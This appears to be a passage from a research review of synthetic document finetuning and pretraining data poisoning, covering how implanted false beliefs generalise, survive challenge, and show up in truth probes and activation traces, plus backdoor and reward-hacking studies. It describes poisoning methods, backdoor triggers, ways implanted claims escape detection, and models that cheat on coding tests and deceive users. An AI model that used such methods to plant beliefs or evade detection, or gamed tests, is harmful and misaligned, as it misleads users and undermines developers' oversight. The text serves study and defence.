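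For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 related statements that should become more likely, the negation of each, and 20 control statements whose likelihood should not change. For the dwarf planet claim, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. One control statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The table shows the average change in the probe's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

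| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

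The dwarf planet claim was a poor test, because the probe already rated it at 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. The other two claims are more informative. In the smaller model, the probe's ratings of related statements moved about half as far as its ratings of the claims themselves, as a rational agent's beliefs might well do. In the larger model, the rating of the cake claim rose a lot, while the ratings of related statements hardly moved.

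The estimates are also logically inconsistent. When a statement becomes more probable, its negation should become less probable by the same amount. After the cake training, the estimated probability of related statements rose by 0.27 in the smaller model, while that of their negations fell by only 0.06. The probe may explain part of this mismatch, since it was built to separate true from false statements, not to give accurate probabilities. Still, the pattern looks more like separate adjustments than a consistent change in belief.

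The unwanted changes in control statements occurred mainly in the smaller model, but with two models and three claims, this is only weak evidence about the effect of size. The larger model also did not adjust some related statements, which fits poorly with the strong results that Slocum and colleagues got from a 70-billion-parameter model. However, they asked for written answers and did not probe related statements in this way.

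Training also made it harder for the probe to tell plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's average estimate was 0.90 for true statements and 0.02 for false ones, a gap of 0.88. After training on the three claims, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67. The researcher attributed this to false facts in particular, because training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.88 and 0.89. But training on mathematical reasoning, which was not meant to teach anything false, reduced the gap to 0.75. Much of the drop could therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text. Synthetic documents about true facts would have been a better control.

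### Attitudes and later training

A claim can also carry over to what a model favours or does, as distinct from what it infers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compared finetuning on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative views with finetuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The shift produced by the conversations weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but still affected a practical task that measured gender bias. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to closely related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and did not change their behaviour on practical tasks.

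Slocum and colleagues found that their models did use implanted claims in practical tasks, probably because those tasks required something different. A recipe needs a temperature, so a model that has learned the wrong one will naturally use it. Documents about factory farming give a model facts that someone can know without acting differently. Slocum and colleagues also note that they studied isolated factual beliefs, and that implanting values or large systems of connected beliefs may be different.

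Narrow training can nevertheless change answers on distant subjects if it teaches an attitude. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) measured how far models moved from scientific towards credulous answers after finetuning on material about food. Models trained on the pseudoscientific version shifted by 0.88 on questions about health, 0.87 on history and archaeology, 0.86 on weather lore, and 0.58 on financial decisions. The shift did not decline steadily with distance from the subject of food. These models had presumably learned a way of answering rather than a fact about food, so the result contrasts with those for implanted claims.

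A more demanding test is whether an implanted claim affects what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. A coding model might make its program exit before any test runs. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful plans. Telling the model in a prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this other bad behavior.

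Jose and Stastny tried to replace that prompt with an implanted belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including some on practical tasks and consequences. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which taught it to cheat.

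After this later training, the model was more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for those models. If the belief had carried over, the model should have learned to cheat without becoming worse in other respects. The prompt still worked, with scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

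The same method succeeded when the documents created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model had also learned to cheat, it justified actions by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. They conclude that SDF can add associations that shape later learning, but at this scale cannot reliably override strong existing ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

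That conclusion rests on one model, one training environment and only two associations, which differed in other ways besides novelty. The link between cheating and misalignment may also be unusually strong. Still, the experiment is the clearest case so far of a model that passes tests of related tasks and consequences but does not behave as we would expect if it held the implanted belief. The result is especially striking because the documents contained ten times as many tokens as the standard SDF set.

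Changing a model's belief incompletely may make it more misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts and never acknowledge that they were false. A probe measured how strongly each trained model still favoured the true statement over the false one. Misalignment was greatest in the models that still favoured the true statement most strongly, and least in those where the false claim had fully replaced it. This is a correlation across facts, so some other property of the facts could explain it. The models were also trained on instructions to assert falsehoods, which most planted documents do not contain.

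### Unrelated questions

An implanted claim should not affect answers on unrelated subjects, but SDF often causes overspill, in which a model brings up the claim where the original model would not. One example is the ALS drug that turned up in career advice. When nearly every training document is about one subject, a model can lower its penalty by predicting that subject everywhere.

Overspill measures how readily a model raises a subject, not whether the model believes anything about it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Some named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better for uncovering the claim, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary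 web text does.

The researchers tried several remedies besides the mixture of web text and the untrained opening tag that they finally adopted.

| Measure | Effect on overspill | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount of ordinary web text | Reduced it | Little loss |
| Web text and an opening tag left out of the penalty | Reduced it further | Little loss |
| The same tag, but included in the penalty | Not the main problem | Lower on some harder tests |
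| 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 | Reduced it strongly | Lower |
| A very strong penalty for changing predictions on web text | Reduced it, but less than the tag | Minimal loss |

Even with the adopted remedy, models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did, which makes the results for distant questions harder to interpret. A model that brings up Fibonacci ratios too often will tend to mention them when estimating tuition revenue, and a judge may count that as successful generalisation. Tests of distant consequences are more convincing when researchers also show that the model doesn't mention the claim where it is irrelevant.

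Overspill also leaves traces in a model's activations when the model processes ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's activations before and after SDF on 2,000 samples of web text unrelated to the implanted claims. The average difference corresponded largely to words about the claim. When they added more of this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the planted documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened these traces, but also affected how well the model's answers fitted the false claim.

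Sutradhar and Roger found another unwanted change, in whether models could tell real things from invented ones. They had models complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", with e standing for one of 24 real or 24 fictional names, and calculated

reality separation = average p(real) for real names − average p(real) for fictional names

A model that tells the two apart perfectly scores 1, and one that cannot tell them apart scores 0. Models trained with SDF on a single claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell them apart, even though the names were unrelated to the claim. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

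## Whether an implanted claim survives challenge

Most of the tests so far did not challenge the implanted claim. Users sometimes do, by disagreeing with an answer, pasting in a text that contradicts it or telling the model to reconsider. Slocum and colleagues tested their implanted claims against all three kinds of challenge, and in most of the tests compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing.

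### Pressure in conversation

The main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B used three tests: a system prompt warning the model that its finetuning taught it something false (self-scrutiny), a text in which it had to find the error, and a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet. SDF-trained models lost little belief under self-scrutiny, usually failed to find the error, and mostly kept their claims to the end of the debate. The exceptions were some of the egregious claims. Claims implanted through a system prompt held up much less well, both under self-scrutiny and in debate. Weight editing also did badly, but it had implanted little belief to begin with, so these results are weak evidence about how robust a successful edit would be.

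In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, with 59% against. One of the claims in the planted documents was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Under self-scrutiny, the SDF-trained model still answered that it had passed, "according to verified information", while the prompted and edited models gave the true result. When asked to find the error in a text about the vote, the SDF-trained model made a muddled remark about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

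In this example, the debate was a fairly gentle test. The opposing model attacked the narrow margin at length, but in the printed arguments it never said that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF-trained model defended the claim with details from its training documents, such as high rural turnout, and increasingly with general remarks about how complex the matter was. The judge's ambiguous verdicts don't count towards the implanted belief rate, so a model can give vaguer answers under pressure without lowering its score.

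Sutradhar and Roger found a similar ordering in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 documents per claim. SDF-trained models kept their claims more often than models that had the claim in the prompt, including the model that Sutradhar and Roger had trained to treat such claims as its own knowledge. In one test, a user asks whether the model is sure and then tells it that authoritative sources disagree. The model passes only if it asserts the claim at the start and after both challenges. Another test uses questions that take the truth for granted. For example, one false claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies high in the Himalayas, and the model was asked for the best ferry routes for seeing the city's skyline from the water.

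The researcher behind the honey replication suggested testing whether a model keeps to a claim that conflicts with another of its goals. Slocum and colleagues ran such a test, using scenarios in which an answer based on the false claim would cause real harm. They compared SDF-trained models with the original model instructed to pretend the claim was true. On subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, the SDF-trained models gave answers that fitted the false claim much more often than the pretending model did. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, though it does not extend to egregious claims.

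SDF might also install something close to a backdoor that is triggered by a plain question about the claim. To check, the researchers surrounded the question with up to ten unrelated and provocative clauses, which can defeat shallow finetuning. Belief did not fall, which they take as evidence against a "trigger reflex". This evidence is weak because the question still named the subject, and a backdoor's trigger also works at the end of a passage of ordinary text.

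### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to notice a contradiction, so Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the knowledge cutoff. They told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was, and varied how long it thought. In some runs they asked for 0 to 30 reasoning steps, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for an amount of thought equivalent to between five seconds and a working day. In others they forced an exact length by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and blocking the end-of-reasoning token when it came too early.

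None of these methods consistently reduced belief in any class of claim tested. The longest reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

The model also rarely switched between the false and true versions while reasoning, doing so in 10% of cases or fewer. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but it still settled on 450°F. Most of the extra reasoning seems to have elaborated on an answer the model had already reached. The researchers suggest that current training gives models no incentive to question their factual beliefs, and that future training might. A model that used its extra reasoning to check its beliefs might therefore do better than this one.

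### Contrary evidence in the context and in training

Showing a model the truth weakens an implanted belief far more than telling the model to think harder. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF-trained models believed the implanted claims substantially less when a search tool appeared to return web pages describing the truth in full. Less detailed challenges had little effect. When the researchers pointed out a fact that contradicted the claim, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept the claim.

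A comparison with the original model suggests that the implanted beliefs were not shallow. When the search tool returned pages supporting the false claim, the original model tended to adopt it, although it had learned the truth in pretraining. For most classes of claim, false pages swayed the original model about as much as true pages swayed the SDF-trained one. Both models seem to follow detailed text in their context, especially when it looks like a search result. The same text had less effect in a system prompt. If a chatbot has a search tool, accurate web pages could therefore often override an implanted claim when the chatbot answers, just as a false page about hot dogs could mislead a chatbot with no false belief in its weights.

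Warnings had much less effect when they came during training. The researchers began every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were false, and a third labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, models easily recognised from the notices that the documents were false, but they apparently did not use this ability during training.

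Knowing about the method did not protect models either. Before implanting claims, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post that introduced SDF. In a separate test, they put the post in the system prompt of models that already had implanted claims. Neither step affected the models' belief in the claims.

### The inverse cube law of gravity

After SDF on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

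The two laws make very different predictions. If the distance between two bodies doubles, the force between them falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The Moon provides a simple check. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, and gravity at the surface accelerates a falling object at 9.8 metres per second squared. At the Moon's distance, the acceleration should therefore be

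inverse square law: 9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027

inverse cube law: 9.8 / 60³ ≈ 0.000045

The Moon's real acceleration is 0.0027 m/s², which follows from the size of its orbit and its period of 27.3 days. A 70-billion-parameter model almost certainly learned all these numbers in pretraining, but an ordinary physics problem doesn't require the model to compare them.

One could say that the model's real belief is the one it gives when criticising the text, and that it uses the false law only out of habit. It could hardly pick out the right error unless it had kept the true law in some form. The request to criticise does imply that the text contains an error, which might lead a model to reject whatever it reads, but more plausible claims survived the same request. But users mostly see a model's answers to ordinary questions, and those followed the false law.

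Similarly, someone who sets the kitchen clock ten minutes fast may hurry after glancing at it, but will say it is wrong if asked. We would say that this person knows the clock is fast, because a moment's thought corrects the mistake. But longer reasoning did not weaken even the egregious claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, so a model may need someone to tell it that there is an error to find. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to answer the original question again after criticising the text, the correction carried over for egregious claims, and the new answers fitted the false version much less often.

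The model applies the false law by default and rejects it when it has a reason to look for a mistake, so neither answer alone is its belief. Churina and colleagues found that a poisoned model favoured "cheetah" until its last layers, which suggests how one set of weights could produce both answers.

### Truth probes

If a model has kept the true version of a fact, its activations may reveal this even when its answers do not. Researchers build a truth probe and apply it as follows:

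1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false and that have nothing to do with the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues made theirs from 200 multiple-choice questions on encyclopaedia topics.
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at the last token in one layer, here layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each statement.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula below gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
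4. They check that the probe also works on other sets of simple statements.
5. They apply it to the implanted claim and to the true claim that it was meant to replace.

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If w · h + b is 0, the probe gives a probability of 0.5. A value of 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. The probe divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary, with true statements on one side and false ones on the other.

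Standard probes of this kind classified most claims implanted with SDF as true and the facts those claims contradicted as false. The most egregious claims were exceptions. Claims in a system prompt also scored highly, so standard probes seem to detect what a model is currently treating as true, which is weaker than firm belief.

The researchers then built adversarial probes to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on statements from 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The 20 implanted truths served as a control, because without them a probe could have succeeded just by detecting which claims came from synthetic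 documents.

The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted false claims as false. They missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The later misses are unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. The three earlier ones are more surprising, because the original training data reported the truth about those events. With only five claims about earlier events, the true miss rate for such claims could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A miss also shows only that this procedure found no difference, and a probe with more examples or a curved boundary might find one.

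Slocum and colleagues, in their summary of the work, treat a high error rate on adversarial probes as a sign of genuine belief. They warn in the paper that a low error rate does not necessarily mean disbelief.

They found some support for that warning when they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that often correspond to recognisable themes, to examine a probe. The probe relied on components for truth and falsity, but also on others that respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising, so the probe may have detected that a claim was odd. The implanted truths would not fully control for this if their documents put less emphasis on how surprising the claims were. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the probe's training, it identified false claims about earlier events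 more easily, probably because it could also use signs of synthetic origin.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to convert a middle layer's activations into words that the model may be close to producing. This lens resembles the logit lens but first multiplies the activations by a fitted matrix that approximates what the later layers would do to them. They then counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer based on a false claim.

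With the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. An SDF-trained model also produced them for false claims it had not been trained on, so training had not simply suppressed the words in general. For its own implanted claim, they were about as rare as when it recalled true facts. This is consistent with the adversarial probe results if an implanted claim leaves a detectable mark that does not label it as false. But the two experiments used different models and claims, and a model could reject a claim without producing any of the counted words.

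### Traces of narrow finetuning

Some of the traces that finetuning leaves in a model's activations have little to do with truth. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues studied such traces in 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained with SDF. Like Slocum and colleagues, they used the average change in activations on ordinary text, here called δ. They measured δ at each of the first five tokens. When they converted δ at the most informative position into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning data. They gave these words, and some text generated by adding δ to the activations, to an agent based on GPT-5. After asking the models up to five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with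 50 questions.

For SDF-trained models, the agent's description counted as a success if it named the subject of the documents. Its description of one cake-baking model earned 3 out of 5 for mentioning technical culinary instruction and professional dessert protocols. The documents' subject is easier to identify from the trace than the specific claim they made, and the trace is not evidence that the model believes that claim.

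The group think the trace is a form of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. Three small models then predicted their finetuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during finetuning, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones removed the trace but also some of the belief.

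A few hundred planted documents in a pretraining corpus would be an extreme case of mixing. If the overfitting explanation is right, they would probably leave no readable trace of this kind, so finding no trace in a model would not rule out a planted claim.

### After further training

Developers often train a model further after it has learned a claim. Backdoors fade slowly under clean training and much faster under training that contradicts them. A literature search found no study of how quickly claims implanted with SDF fade under either kind of training, whether the document set was small or large.

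The nearest evidence concerns direct weight edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed facts in several models and then finetuned the models on unrelated tasks, mostly multiple-choice commonsense questions. The table shows how many of 100 edits succeeded before and after this finetuning, for AlphaEdit and for MEMIT, an older editing method.

| Model | Editing method | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
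|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Edits usually became less reliable even though nothing in the finetuning data was meant to correct them, but the amount of decay varied widely. Full finetuning removed most edits from some models and almost none from others. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares edited facts with facts that a model learned in the ordinary way. In GPT2-XL, about 80% of the model's own knowledge survived each of four kinds of later finetuning, and edited facts survived less often.

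These results may not apply to SDF. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in directions the model's existing knowledge does not use, so later training can disturb them without raising the training penalty. SDF changes the weights through ordinary training on many kinds of documents, which may tie a claim more closely to other knowledge and make it harder to remove. To find out, researchers could implant the same claims with 250, 2,000 and 40,000 documents, continue training on unrelated text or on text that states the truth, and repeat the tests at intervals. Implanting true claims in the same way would show how much of any loss was ordinary forgetting.

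Some implanted claims may also fade faster than backdoors. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, but text about baking often gives the right oven temperature, so a developer who trains the model further on such text could correct a false claim about the temperature without knowing it was there. A false claim about an obscure subject might last much longer, because little later text would contradict it.

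## Whether the 250-document result holds for beliefs

Ordinary text keeps contradicting a false claim about oven temperatures, but it hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger. This difference limits how far anyone can stretch the result of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 poisoned documents backdoored every size of model they pretrained. A reader might infer that 250 documents could also make a model believe something false:

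1. About 250 poisoned documents install a backdoor in a model of any tested size.
2. A model learns a false belief in the same way as it learns a backdoor.
3. Therefore about 250 poisoned documents implant a false belief.

In models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor that produces gibberish. They aren't enough for every behaviour, since Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their backdoor with fewer than 750 examples. Even if 250 documents were enough for any backdoor, there would be reason to doubt that they could implant a false belief, because models may not learn beliefs in the same way.

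The 250-document result holds for beliefs only if implanting a belief takes about as few documents as implanting a backdoor, and if that number doesn't grow with the rest of the training data. It isn't enough that both kinds of poisoned document change the weights through the same loss and the same updates.

One reason the 250-document result may not hold for beliefs is that a belief has to affect a wider range of inputs. A gibberish backdoor only has to work on inputs that contain one phrase, which also appears in every poisoned document. A false belief about baking has to show up when a user asks for a recipe, plans a commercial kitchen or asks in Korean. These inputs share no phrase, so the documents have to connect the claim with baking itself.

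The standard of success also differs, because a gibberish backdoor works if the model outputs any nonsense, but an implanted belief must produce answers with particular content. A weak test of belief narrows the gap considerably. When Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, up to about 90 unopposed passages per fact were enough. Slocum and colleagues wanted answers that fitted a whole false account, and generally needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With an easy enough test, one could therefore still conclude that the 250-document result holds for beliefs, but that conclusion would mean much less than it seems to.

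The most important difference is probably the amount of text on the other side, and a small calculation shows how much it could matter.

### A toy model of competing documents

The following model is an illustration and does not come from any experiment. Suppose every document on a subject gives either the false version of a fact or the true one. The learner doesn't know how often documents give the false version, and starts out treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n poisoned documents and m contrary ones, it should expect the false version next with probability

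P(false) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next event from a count of past ones. It is nearly the same as the earlier backdoor formula, q = N / (N + k). The added 1 and 2 only keep the learner from being certain after a single document.

| Poisoned documents (n) | Contrary documents (m) | P(false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.996 |
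| 250 | 250 | 0.500 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 0.048 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 |

As before, a backdoor with a strange trigger has an m of about zero in a corpus of any size.

For a claim about a well-covered subject, m grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues pretrained models on about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of clean text. A subject with 1,000 true documents in the smallest of those corpora would have about 43,000 in the largest, and even odds would require an equal number of false documents in each case. The same formula therefore gives a constant number of documents for a backdoor but a constant share for a contested claim.

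It also predicts that implanting a claim nothing contradicts should take as few documents as a backdoor. If that is right, the 250-document result might hold for an invented championship or an obscure company even though it fails for the capital of France. The experiment in which Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents can't settle this, because it covered claims that something in pretraining contradicts and left out claims about events after the knowledge cutoff.

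### Where the toy model works and where it fails

The closest test of the formula uses mathematics. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs, the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem. In others, each wrong solution contained a random error. Krestnikov then measured

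share = P(correct solution) / [P(correct solution) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)]

With equal numbers of true and false documents, the toy model predicts a share of 50%. When the false documents followed a consistent rule, the correct solution's share was 49.3% in a model with 86 million parameters, counting only problems whose solutions were equally long. In later runs on models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, its share was between 49.3% and 50.7%, so being true gave the correct solution no advantage in any of these models.

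The numbers also moved in the right direction when the mixture was uneven. With the false rule behind 60% of the solutions, models found the false solution likelier in 72% of pairs, and with 80%, in 90% of pairs. (A model that followed the formula exactly would have preferred it in every pair, so the match is only approximate.)

Random errors did worse than the consistent rule, with the correct solution getting 59.0% against them in the 86-million-parameter model. Adding more random errors lowered this share, but it stayed above the proportion of correct solutions in the training data. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution got 36%, although only 20% of the solutions in the training data were correct. So it matters whether false documents agree with each other. Planted documents that all agree resemble the consistent rule, but a set full of contradictions,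 like some early SDF drafts, may have less effect than its size suggests.

False solutions didn't always do as well as correct ones, even when they followed a consistent rule. With one rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, the correct solution kept an advantage, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why. Artificial maths problems also differ greatly from facts about the world, although a consistent swap of names in Wikipedia paragraphs (Tokyo for Paris everywhere, for example) gave much the same result as most of the consistent rules.

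Krestnikov's models had learned nothing before training on the contradictory claims. Most implanted claims are added to a model that has already learned the truth, and the runs by Churina and colleagues show how well the formula works in that case. The table applies the formula to their 3-billion-parameter model, counting only the passages in the last stage of training.

| Passages per fact in the last stage | Odds from the formula | Measured odds, on average |
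|---|---|---|
| About 89 false, none true | 90 to 1 for the false answer | About 120 to 1 for the false answer |
| About 87 false, about 780 true | 9 to 1 for the true answer | 20 to 1 or more for the true answer |

This crude formula fits better than expected, but only if we ignore everything the model read in pretraining, which must have included a great many true statements about the capital of France. If m included even 5,000 of them, the formula would give the claim in the 89 false passages a probability of about 0.02, yet the model clearly favored that claim. Text from the last stage of training evidently influenced the model far more than earlier text.

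The order of training therefore changes the answer for the same claim. In finetuning, m is close to zero even for Paris, while documents planted on the web compete with everything else on the subject in the same pretraining run. The SDF results come from finetuning, the easier case, and 500 documents were still usually too few, although the formula gives 0.998. Real models have a threshold that the formula omits, and it is probably higher for a detailed false account than for a single word.

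The size of the corpus can matter even when nothing in it contradicts the planted text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times. The models memorised such text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus. For example, models remember a password better if it appears once in a small corpus than if it appears once in a large one, even when neither corpus contains a rival password. Models could also forget text that they saw only early in training.

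That seems to conflict with what Souly and colleagues found, because doubling the clean text made no difference to their backdoor. But the two experiments measured different things. Repeating a passage exactly is harder than producing nonsense on cue, and a model forgets something it saw once more easily than something it saw 250 times. It isn't clear whether a belief that nothing in the training data contradicts would behave more like the memorised passage or the backdoor. *Hubble* is about memorised text, and a model can believe a claim without remembering any document that contained it.

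*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* poses a more serious problem for the toy model. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Because the people were invented, nothing on the web contradicted these facts. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts after about 3,000 exposures to each biography, whereas the toy model would predict a confidence of 0.9997. The model began to learn the biographies only when their share passed about 30%. Recall in larger models also jumped once the share passed a threshold.

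Gu and colleagues explain that a small model has limited capacity, which training uses for whatever reduces the loss most. A fact that rarely comes up isn't learned, however many times it appears in total, because using that capacity for the rest of the text reduces the loss more. They predicted and confirmed that the threshold falls as models get larger. Training on fewer biographies while keeping their total share the same also helped, because each one then came up more often.

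Their biographies described 320,000 people and contained 1.6 million facts, all of which very small models had to learn. Planting a single claim is easier. By a rough calculation, each biography made up about 1 token in 1.1 million at the 30% threshold. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues made up a larger share of their largest corpus, about 1 token in 620,000, and the model trained on it was nearly 200 times larger. So these results don't suggest that 250 documents about one uncontradicted claim would fall below the threshold in a corpus of that size. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the figure that Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3, the same documents would make up only 1 token in 36 million. Whether a model would still learn the claim depends on how fast the threshold falls as models grow, and extrapolating from the small models trained on the biographies is risky.

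Observations of ordinary pretraining don't help show whether learning a fact depends on the number of times it appears or on its share of the corpus. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to recall a fact that appears more often in the corpus, and that this pattern is visible early in training. But within a single corpus, a fact that appears twice as often also has twice the share, so the two explanations predict the same pattern.

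Another problem is that m, the number of contrary documents, cannot be counted properly, because facts support one another. A model could have strong evidence against an inverse cube law without having read a sentence that denies it, since every table of planetary orbits is evidence against it. A false claim about methane in Roman concrete likewise conflicts with a good deal of chemistry.

Some documents also influence a model more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models trained on conflicting facts learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text and tend to repeat its version of the facts, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. They suggest that models rely on features that usually occur in text that agrees with the majority. Slocum and colleagues found no such advantage, but their training set had no documents that contradicted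 the ones they added. On the web, 250 carefully written documents could have more effect than 250 careless ones, but a well-edited encyclopaedia that contradicts them could still have more.

### Backdoors and beliefs at the same poisoning rate

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* comes closest to a matched comparison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They tested three backdoors and one attack without a trigger, which they call belief manipulation, and trained a separate set of models for each.

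All the poisoned documents were imitation conversations between a user and an assistant. They used the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format the new models later learned. After pretraining, the researchers turned each model into a chat assistant by finetuning it on good answers and then using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

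| Attack | Trigger | Planted behaviour | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Writing gibberish | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeating the text of the prompt | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Complying with harmful requests | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
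| Belief manipulation | No | Favouring a chosen answer in a comparison | A consistent shift towards that answer |

The belief attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For products, the researchers picked the favoured side at random (for example, HP over Epson). For facts, they always picked the wrong answer (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest). GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, with an answer for each side. The poisoned documents used 40 of these questions, and the researchers kept the other 10 for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

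This is an easy test of belief. The test questions were new but asked for the same comparison, so the results show only whether the models had learned to restate the claim, not whether they would use it. One printed answer goes slightly beyond restating it. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and invented an area for each state.

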